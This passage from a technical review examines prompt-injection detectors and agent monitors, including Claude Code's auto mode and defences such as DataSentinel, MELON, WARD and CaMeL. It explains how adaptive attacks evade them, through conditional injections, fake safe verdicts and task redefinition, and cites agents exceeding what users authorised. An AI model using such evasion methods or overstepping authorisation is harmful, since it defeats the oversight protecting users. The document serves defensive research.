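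The hook is much more precise than ADR's alerts because it only has to decide whether a string is a working key. That question has a definite answer, and most keys have a recognisable form. Li and colleagues note that such checks fail when the detector has to understand what a tool does or what the user wanted.

### Why half the alerts were false

The benchmark deliberately includes every attack technique, while Uber's real incidents are mostly leaks of credentials and other data. This difference explains why recall on the benchmark can't be applied to real traffic, but it doesn't explain the false alarms.

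Li and colleagues attribute those mainly to complex sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. Such a session may contain passwords in test files, security code and dozens of unusual commands. The harmless tasks that GPT-4 wrote are probably simpler. Abbasi and colleagues measured how much this can matter by running a simple statistical detector on AgentDrift. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, the detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

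The labels also differ. In ADR-Bench, the developers decided in advance which tasks were malicious. At Uber, many of the "false" alerts were doubtful sessions that ADR had passed on as a precaution and an analyst later cleared. Some real cases have no clear answer. In one that Sophos describes, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, where it would run each time the user logged in. The file's name suggested an ordinary application, but the analysts didn't have its contents and couldn't establish its purpose.

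Even without these differences, the same detector could produce both no false alarms on the benchmark and 49% false alerts at Uber. Suppose that 10 sessions in 10,000 expose a credential and ADR catches two thirds of them, or about 6.7. For 34% of alerts to be real and 49% false, it would have to raise about 9.6 false alarms, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1%. A detector with that rate would have a 78% chance of raising none in 260 harmless tasks. The benchmark is therefore too small to reliably detect a false-positive rate that matters a great deal at Uber's scale.

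### What 260 harmless tasks can show

If a detector's true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in 260 independent tasks is (1 − *f*)²⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/260) ≈ 1.15%

So ADR's perfect score is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.15%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean up to about 115 false alarms daily.

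Suppose one session in 10,000 contains an attack. With a recall of 67%, ADR would catch two attacks every three days. The table shows how the analysts' daily workload would vary with the false-positive rate, assuming each false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are attacks | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15% | 115 | 0.6% | 19 hours |
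| 0.1% | 10 | 6% | 1.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 | 40% | 10 minutes |

ADR-Bench can't distinguish between these three rows. A benchmark would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. Uber could answer the question without a benchmark just by publishing how many alerts there were, because its analysts already label them.

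Catching each attack also costs more when attacks are rare. On the benchmark, ADR's model costs were $0.26 per attack caught. With one attack in 10,000 sessions, they would be about $360 per attack caught at the same prices, excluding analysts' pay.

The argument for triage also looks stronger at this rate. Removing triage would raise recall from 67% to 80%, catching about one more attack each week. But two false alarms in 260 tasks would mean about 540 more false alarms each week if that rate held. Two is too few for a reliable estimate, but even a tenth of that extra workload might not be worth the additional catch for a company that rarely sees serious attacks.

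The same arithmetic affects most published detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested a classifier for prompt injection whose precision was 89% when one text in ten was an injection. If one in 1,000 were an injection, the same error rates would give a precision of 7%. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' sessions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. ADR-Bench, at 13.9%, is slightly more realistic, but its share of attacks is still 1,390 times that in the example above.

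The choice of model can matter as much as the method. When Abbasi and colleagues assumed that 2% of sessions contained an attack, AlignmentCheck had a precision of about 10% on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, precision was higher with Llama than with Claude, but below 8% with both. A company therefore can't choose a model from one benchmark and assume that the detector's alerts will be as reliable on its own sessions.

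### A two-stage detector in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a similar cascade to approve or block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users had been accepting 93% of permission requests, often without much attention. In auto mode, fixed rules allow routine actions such as reading files, and a model judges the rest. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again with written reasoning, and the second decision is final.

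Anthropic tested a layered detector on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stages in use | Harmless calls blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also dismissed some dangerous actions. The sample had only 52 unauthorised actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

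The 0.4% false-positive rate is per call, while ADR's figures are per session. If errors were independent, a detector with that rate would wrongly block at least one call in about 11% of sessions of 28.5 calls, the average length in ADR-Bench. That would be too often if an analyst had to investigate each block. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way, so a false alarm causes little disruption. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

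Auto mode also uses less evidence than ADR. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tools' results. This keeps injected text in the results from reaching the classifier and stops the agent from arguing for a bad action. Anthropic found that adding the reasoning and results made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. ADR's developers, however, consider the agent's reasoning essential for understanding why it acted. The two designs have not been compared on the same test, so it isn't clear which is right, and the answer may differ between blocking an action and investigating a session.

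Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the detector with human reviewers. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The test environment was artificial, so the testers may have been less careful than with their own files. But they also caught fewer of the commands as the session went on, from about 17% early to 5% after 50 requests. Uber has seen employees approve more than 50 actions in a session, which suggests that human review is a poor substitute for a detector when requests are that frequent.

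Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The detector's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and part of the improvement came on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at indirect injection against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence of the detector's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when it was switched off. It does support Uber's explanation for why successful injections are rare.

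BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favourable result from a stress test with 128 scenarios, which varied how precisely the user had specified the task and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 142 dangerous actions, and auto mode missed 115 of them, or 81%. It also blocked 20% of the harmless ones. A fixed rule allowed some of the missed actions before they reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the dangerous actions it judged. The labels came mainly from another language model, and the scenarios covered only four kinds of maintenance work, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The result does suggest that the 17% miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users express what they want.

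Recall in ordinary use is the hardest figure to obtain, because nobody reviews the sessions a detector clears. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its agent monitor misses in real traffic. A company could have analysts read a random sample of cleared sessions, but if one in 10,000 contained an attack, the sample would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including one. Staging attacks, as Uber does, produces an estimate much faster, but only for the kinds of attack the testers think of.

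## Why do detectors built on known attacks miss new ones?

Attackers can use kinds of attack that a detector's testers didn't think of. Developers mainly turn past injections into detectors by listing suspicious wording, training a classifier on examples, or setting a hidden test that an injection should disrupt. All three methods work only if future attacks share some feature with past ones. An attacker who knows the feature, or finds it by trial and error, can write an injection without it.

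### Text signatures

A text signature describes wording from earlier attacks. When an agent fetches a web page, a filter first normalises the text so that superficial changes can't hide a match. It might convert the text to lower case, delete invisible characters, replace Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and decode common encodings such as Base64. It then searches the result with regular expressions, as code scanners do. If nothing matches, the filter passes the page to the agent. If a pattern matches, the filter can delete that passage and pass on the rest, or block the whole page. Deleting the passage keeps the agent working, but a false match may remove something the user needs.

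Signatures rely on new attacks reusing the wording of old ones. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the patterns in prompt-shield, an open-source filter, on 8,276 attacks from three outside collections. The patterns caught 64%, 55% and 85% of the attacks in the three collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections that lacked the usual vocabulary. Nobody had written these attacks to avoid prompt-shield, so the misses come from ordinary variation in wording.

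### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of using a list of patterns. Developers collect harmless texts and known injections, label them, and train a small language model to estimate the probability that a text is an injection. The filter blocks any text whose probability is above a threshold. A classifier can catch a paraphrase that no pattern covers because it has learned from many wordings. But it depends on future attacks and future harmless texts resembling its training examples.

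In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran existing classifiers on five collections of attacks against web agents. The table shows the recall of four of these classifiers.

| Classifier | WARD-Test | Popup | EIA | VPI | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 32% | 2% | 12% | 77% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 9% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 8% | 0% |
| BrowseSafe | 19% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 67% |
| WebAgentGuard (larger version) | 85% | 76% | 85% | 78% | 58% |

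Some of these misses were unavoidable because the first three classifiers read only text and can't detect an instruction that appears only in a screenshot. This limitation doesn't explain why Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the attacks in WASP, since BrowseSafe found two thirds of them from the text alone. BrowseSafe's recall ranges from 0% to 95% across collections, so a good result on one didn't predict a good result on another.

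### Hidden tests

A detector can test for an injection's effect on a model instead of its wording. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tells a separate detection model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being inspected. It passes the text as clean if the model repeats the key, and flags it if the key is missing, because something in the text has probably distracted the model.

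Liu and colleagues trained the detection model to be unusually easy to distract, which makes it a more sensitive test. The training is a contest between the detection model *g* and a simulated attacker. Averaged over many texts, it solves

min over *g* { max over *x*′ [ −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*x*′)) − αℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) ] + βℓ(*k*, *g*(*x*)) }

Here *k* is the key, *x* a clean text, *x*′ an attacked one, *f* the application's main model and *y* the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the desired one. The attacker looks for a text that makes *f* produce *y* while *g* still repeats the key. The training then adjusts *g* to stop repeating the key on that text but still repeat it on clean ones. The constants α and β balance these aims.

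In tests on seven language tasks and nine existing attacks, DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of the harmless texts for any task and missed at most 7% of attacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when the attacker wants the model to do the same kind of task it was assigned but get the wrong answer, for example when a spam message is written to pass a spam filter. In web tests by Cao and colleagues, it caught only 43% of the attacks in WARD-Test and none in WASP.

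*MELON* (2025) checks the agent's actions with a hidden test. Like the method in *APEX*, it runs the model a second time on the same tool results with a neutral task, such as writing a summary, that normally needs no tools. It flags an injection if the same tool call appears in both runs.

DataSentinel assumes that an injection will distract any model that reads it. MELON assumes that an injection will have the same effect whatever task the model is doing. Both assumptions fit the familiar kind of injection, which instructs the model to drop its current task and do something else, but either may fail when an injection is written to look like part of the task.

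### One instruction, endless wordings

If an attacker's instruction has six parts and each can be phrased in ten ways, there are a million possible versions. A pattern with lists of synonyms could cover many of them, but the attacker can also switch languages, spread the instruction over several paragraphs, or present it as a table, a log entry or a poem. A defender has to cover all of these because the attacker needs only one that works.

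A larger list would not solve the harder problem, which is that injections don't need suspicious wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that many successful injections were not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user. One family presents the harmful step as a routine part of the user's request, such as updating a record that staff must change whenever they move a meeting. Companies send genuine notices like this every day, and as with the contracts department's email, the text alone doesn't show which ones are attacks.

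A detector that flagged every notice asking for an extra step would also flag ordinary office email. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the first version of Prompt Guard caught every example of one sophisticated attack, but it also flagged between 60% and 100% of the harmless texts, depending on the task. Raising its threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

### Twelve defences under attack

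Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Six are detectors: the classifiers Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, Protect AI's classifier, Google's Model Armor, DataSentinel and MELON. The other six change the prompt or train the model to resist attacks.

The researchers distinguish three levels of access: an attacker may know a model's internal workings, see its outputs with their probabilities, or see only the outputs. Against the four filters, the search program received the detector's verdict and, where available, its confidence score. All the attacks use the same loop, which proposes some text, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write better ones.

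In the search attack, a language model wrote new injections after reading earlier ones and the agent's responses. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied set of the highest-rated ones. The attack could make up to 800 attempts per case. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Detector | Success of standard attack | Success of search attack | Median attempts to first success | Tasks completed without attacks |
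|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the standard attack completely, so that test alone would have made both look excellent. The median number of attempts was below 50 for every detector, excluding cases where the search failed. PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would resist attacks as well if its developers reduced its false alarms to a practical level. Protect AI's detector sometimes removed the secret the attacker wanted to steal because it mistook the secret for an attack, and the researchers excluded those cases.

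A fixed test can even make an undefended model look safe. Without a detector, the standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. Adding Prompt Guard 2 left that rate at 75%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. These results therefore depend on the model as well as the detector.

Attacking DataSentinel required a different method because the same text has to fool the detection model and redirect the main model. The researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that come closer to the goal. The attacking model failed at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. The successful texts redefined the user's task instead of replacing it, for example by making one kind of classification a step in another. They got past DataSentinel in every case. DataSentinel's training had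 included an adaptive attacker, but that attacker could change only a short string placed before a fixed instruction.

MELON was vulnerable because it assumed that an injection works in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to trigger the harmful call only in the real run. Success rose to 95% when the attacking model had a full description of MELON, because it soon wrote conditional injections that take effect during the user's task but not during a summary.

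Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 cases that both the participants and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The comparison isn't completely fair, since hundreds of people had many independent starts and the program had one.

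An earlier study reached a similar conclusion about agents. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

### What feedback is worth to an attacker

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that a stranger planting text on a web page may not have. Nasr and colleagues allowed large budgets because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how large a budget that would take. Their search program also learned from each verdict, whereas a real attacker may never find out whether a detector caught an email or the agent ignored it.

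However, an attacker can often recreate these conditions for a published detector. Meta has released Prompt Guard, so anyone can run a private copy and test thousands of wordings without raising an alarm. A company's private rules are harder to copy, but an attacker may still learn something about them by seeing which messages get a reply.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the effect of repeated attempts. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that must protect a previous user's password. An attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and sees the responses to its earlier attempts, while the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles in 945 contests.

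| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a test that allowed only one attempt would have missed nearly all the successful attacks. The rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more.

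Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no history succeeded in none. Denying attackers feedback could therefore help defenders, although the test was small.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful sequences of injections, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different one. A new defence tested with attacks that defeated another model can therefore look strong only because those attacks don't suit the model it protects.

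The defenders in this benchmark were models without a separate detector, so the percentages don't measure how often a particular filter would fail. But they show why results from one round, or from a fixed collection of attacks, don't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps trying.

### Stacked detectors

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined, even though an attack must then get past all of them. They give no separate success rates for the combinations, so it isn't clear how much extra work the added detectors caused for the attacker.

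Stacking detectors helps less against an adaptive attacker, as a simple calculation suggests. If two independent detectors each miss 20% of possible wordings, only 4% get past both, as in the earlier example, so an attacker with one attempt will usually fail. An attacker who can test random wordings privately needs about 25 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.04). A third independent detector of the same quality raises this to 125. Both are well below the 800 attempts that the search program had, and a program that learns from its failures should need fewer. An attacker also needs fewer attempts if the detectors share blind spots.

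Stacking detectors helps most when the attacker can't practise against them, or when they use different evidence. A second text classifier may have learned from much the same examples as the first, so it may miss the same attacks. Rewording the text doesn't get an attack past a check on where the text came from or where a tool call is going.

### What cheap filters still stop

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers copy a published injection and send it to as many targets as possible, and a filter that recognises it takes little compute to run. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combines text patterns and a classifier with rules about the source of each text and checks on the chatbot's answers. On a test set of 5,080 samples, this combination cut the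 attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless cases and added a median delay of 61 milliseconds.

Whether this defence of filters holds depends on the filter. In the AgentDojo tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Model Armor reduced the success rate of the standard, widely known attack only from 30% to 28%, and Prompt Guard 2 reduced it to 26%. A company can't assume a filter catches even crude attacks until it has tested the filter on its own agent.

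### New signals from text

Munirathinam argues that defenders need different signals, not just better patterns and classifiers, and proposes seven borrowed from other fields. By July 2026, prompt-shield included four of them.

One method comes from bioinformatics, where researchers align two DNA sequences and allow for small differences between them. Prompt-shield aligns a text with known attack phrases in the same way, giving partial credit for synonyms and inserted words. On one public test set, this raised the filter's F1 score from 0.03 to 0.38. It also raised the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on a separate set of 339 harmless texts chosen to resemble attacks. When an attacker who knew the table of synonyms chose words outside it, the number of attacks the alignment detector caught fell from 19 of 20 to none. The method lets a signature match more wordings, but it still starts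 from old attacks.

Another detector looks for an abrupt change in writing style, which may mean somebody inserted a passage into a document. It had a perfect F1 score on prompt-shield's own synthetic test but scored zero on 50 new business documents, even without an attacker adapting to it. The patterns, the alignment detector and the style detector together did much better on the new documents. Their scores imply that they caught 22 of 30 attacks and raised false alarms on two of 20 harmless documents.

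Munirathinam also tested 20 injections made too short for the style detector to analyse. That detector missed all 20, but the full set of detectors caught them all. This supports using varied signals against an attacker who has studied only one of them. The test didn't cover an attacker who can revise the text against the whole set, as Nasr and colleagues did.

A third technique tracks near misses. If one source sends several texts that score just below the threshold, prompt-shield temporarily becomes stricter with that source. In one test, ten such texts caused it to block a later one that would normally have passed. The benchmark by Jain and colleagues provides some support for this idea. When the defending model had a record of earlier attempts, the same attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. But an attacker can avoid creating a history by using several accounts or practising on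 a private copy.

### A guard trained against an attacker

With WARD, Cao and colleagues tried to correct the narrow training that limits other trained classifiers. WARD reads the user's instruction, the page's text and a screenshot. Its initial training set has about 177,000 examples from real websites and simulated platforms, split almost equally between harmless and malicious. Many of the harmless examples contain added banners, messages or notices, so WARD can't learn to treat all added text as an attack.

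The second stage of training covers text aimed at the guard. An attacker can add a fake verdict that the page is safe, written in the guard's output format. When Cao and colleagues placed such text in the code of malicious pages, the larger WebAgentGuard's recall on WARD-Test fell from 85% to 23%. WARD caught every such attack in all five collections. Before the second stage, the smaller WARD model had caught only 38% of these attacks in WASP.

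In the third stage, an attacking model writes new injections and keeps a record of which ones worked. Another model discards any that aren't realistic attacks, and the developers train WARD on the remaining injections that evaded it. They then repeat the process with the improved guard. Against an attacker with ten attempts per case, this reduced the share of cases in which an injection evaded the smaller WARD model from 29% to 6%, and from 22% to 3% for the larger one.

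These results are much better than those of the older classifiers. On ordinary web tasks, WARD wrongly flagged only 0.2% to 0.35% of steps, and the agents completed at most 0.4% fewer tasks. But the test used the same attack program and attacking model as the training, although on unfamiliar sites. It also allowed only ten attempts. The search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 20 to 46 attempts against the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study, so it would often have failed within ten.

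A second test provides stronger evidence. Cao and colleagues used PIArena, an outside evaluation platform whose attacker uses GPT-5.1 to improve a group of injections over several generations. The 1,700 cases came from tasks that WARD had never trained on, such as summarising reports and completing code. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD, 46% against DataSentinel and 92% against the first Prompt Guard. However, the published comparison omits false-positive rates for these tasks. A guard that flagged almost any unfamiliar document would also have a low attack success rate, so interpreting the 3% requires testing WARD on harmless documents from the same tasks.

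WARD's developers ran all of these tests, and none involved people trying to defeat it. Cao and colleagues have released the model, so outside researchers can now try to defeat it, though attackers can also practise on it. The developers' results suggest that training against an attacker helps a good deal, but DataSentinel had also looked nearly perfect in its own developers' tests.

### Is behaviour harder to disguise?

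Behavioural evidence should generalise better than wording because an attacker's goal limits what the agent can do. For example, the four-step rule for the ticket responds when an agent reads a key and then contacts an unapproved address, however the attacker phrased the instruction. The attacker can try to avoid the rule by changing the agent's behaviour, but some changes will not achieve the goal.

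The contest run by Nasr and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Participants attacked the same task with and without MELON, which compares tool calls, and didn't know whether a defence was present. The table shows the share of submitted injections that succeeded.

| Agent's model | Reasoning | Without MELON | With MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Extended | 11.1% | 0.4% |
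| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Extended | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 2.3% | 1.1% |

MELON reduced the attack success rate for five of the six models. The rate rose for five of six models in a similar contest with Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier, though that contest used a different task and partly different models. Prompt Guard 2 presumably didn't make the agents easier to attack, so the increase probably reflects practice or a different mix of participants. The same factors could have affected the MELON results, and each contest used only one task. Still, the difference suggests that people found MELON harder to get past than Prompt Guard 2.

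A success rate of 0.4% per attempt was not low enough to stop a persistent attacker, because about 170 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. The search program, which learned as it went, needed far fewer. MELON was vulnerable because it inferred the cause of an action from a second run, and the attacker could control how the injected text behaved in that run. Checking a tool call's destination against a fixed list would avoid this weakness but would block some legitimate work.

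Few other behavioural detectors have been tested against an attacker who revises each attempt. Nasr and colleagues attacked Prompt Guard 2, the text filter in Meta's LlamaFirewall, but not AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's actions with the user's request. AlignmentCheck also reads text that the attacker may have influenced, so it could be open to injections that present a harmful step as part of the task. The published evidence on Uber's ADR and Cisco's Quarry doesn't include such an attacker, so their resistance to one is unknown.

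Prompt-shield now also sets a behavioural trap by offering the agent fake tools that no legitimate task requires, so a call to one is a strong sign of an attack. The trap could catch attacks with new wording, but only if the injection leads the agent to call a fake tool. An attacker who names a real tool would avoid it. Munirathinam has so far tested only that the trap functions correctly, not how many attacks it catches.

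Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. Against these defences, the attack would certainly have failed in most of their test cases, because the injected text could not have changed which tools the agent called. This protection works only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

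## If detectors can be evaded, what should a defender still use them for?

A detector that a patient attacker can get past is still useful if it makes attacking riskier, limits the damage or helps a company find out what happened. How much a company should rely on one depends on the alternatives, such as restricting what untrusted text can cause an agent to do or using models trained to ignore injected instructions.

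### Detect and respond

A company can add a sensor to its existing agents without rebuilding them, narrowing their tasks or waiting for a better model. The sensor also finds problems that no attacker caused, such as the exposed credentials at Uber. A theft usually takes several steps, and the defender may need to notice only one of them.

Failed attempts also help the defender. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. Anthropic similarly says in its September 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 that its tests allow hundreds of attempts, but in real use each attempt raises the chance of detection.

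All of these uses depend on someone responding. Cline had an accurate report of its flaw for weeks before the attack and did nothing with it.

### When an imperfect detector deters

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the detector independently catches it with probability *c*, and the company shuts the attacker out after the first catch. An attempt counts as a success only if the detector misses it. The attacker gets another try only if the injection fails and the detector misses that too. The chance of succeeding before being caught is then

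*P* = *p*(1 − *c*) / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

If *p* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.20, the attacker's chance of success is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 17%, so a detector that misses four attempts in five can still stop five attackers in six. If *c* is 0.50, the chance is about 5%. With no detector, the same attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 60 attempts.

Whether it also discourages them from trying depends on what they stand to lose. If success is worth *G* to the attacker and being caught costs *L*, the attack stops being worthwhile when

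*L* / *G* > *p*(1 − *c*) / *c*

A loss worth a fifth of the prize is enough to deter an attacker when *c* is 0.20, and a twentieth is enough when *c* is 0.50. An employee who would be risking a job might well be deterred, but a stranger with a free GitHub account has almost nothing to lose and can open another. Ten such accounts would give an 84% chance of at least one success against the weaker detector and 39% against the better one. To prevent this, the company has to close the route the attacker used as well as the account.

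Late alerts weaken the effect. If the data has already gone when the alert arrives, the attack counts as a success even if the detector catches it, and the attacker's chances rise from 17% to 21% in one case and from 5% to 10% in the other.

### Practice in private

The calculation assumes that every attempt carries a risk. An attacker who can run the same model and detector on a private machine takes no risk until the injection is ready. Finding a text that both works and evades the detector takes an average of 1 / [*p*(1 − *c*)] attempts, which is 25 with the weaker detector and 40 with the better one. The better detector cuts the attacker's chances in live attempts from 17% to 5%, but adds an average of only 15 attempts for an attacker who practises privately.

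The table adds two cases with invented but plausible figures for an attacker who has practised.

| Situation | Live attempt succeeds | Detector catches it | Success before first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice, weaker detector | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| No practice, better detector | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Practice on a complete copy | 80% | 2% | 98% |
| Practice on a copy that lacks one of the company's checks | 80% | 50% | 44% |

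If attackers can practice on a complete copy of the defender's checks, those checks do almost nothing to deter them. The last row is better for the defender because one check uses something the attacker couldn't reproduce, such as the company's list of approved addresses or a fake credential planted on its machines. Public text filters lack this advantage because attackers can test against them in advance. Detectors that use a company's private information are therefore probably the most valuable against a prepared attacker, even if they score no better on a benchmark.

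### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

If attackers can practise until an injection works, a company can try to limit the damage it does. CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, does this by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. For the Jira ticket, a simplified plan might be:

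```
ticket  = read_ticket("OPS-112")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this ticket", ticket)
show_user(summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and keeps the ticket and summary in variables that the planning model never reads. The attacker's instructions reach only the quarantined model. They can make the summary false, but they can't add a line that reads an SSH key or contacts a web address.

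*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. It means only trusted information, mainly the user's request, determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted text can still determine which branch of the plan the agent takes. For example, if the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a forged date can trigger the payment.

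An injection can also change a value that the plan uses. Suppose the user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a document. An attacker who edits the address can redirect the report without altering the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarises CaMeL's defence, which resembles that of Microsoft's FIDES. CaMeL labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and its interpreter checks the labels against policies before each tool call. Somebody has to write those policies, and without them CaMeL protects only the plan.

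*CARI* (2026) lists other designs that restrict agents, including Prompt Flow Integrity, which also labels data, and IsolateGPT, which runs untrusted extensions in separate contexts.

### The price of a fixed plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion, using 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialist agents. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. The drop may therefore shrink as models get better at planning, although it did not shrink steadily with each stronger model.

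Better planning helps less when the necessary steps are in the untrusted text, which is probably why CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn.

CaMeL also needs a description of every tool's output format, which the researchers added because the planning model has to write code for handling the output before seeing any. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters because it generates longer programs. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one benchmark because its interpreter and task-specific policies could not be carried over without replacing the core of the defence.

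### Passing messages between agents

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several protected agents work together. They told a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an injected instruction to email them to an outside address. Neither agent changed its plan, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model added the email to its plan, and the agent sent the records out.

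The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and variables, which it can't. The interpreter rejects any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output, so agents can pass text from the database only as variables.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, with 949 attacked cases per model.

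| Protection | Average attack success rate, five models | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% | 24.6% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

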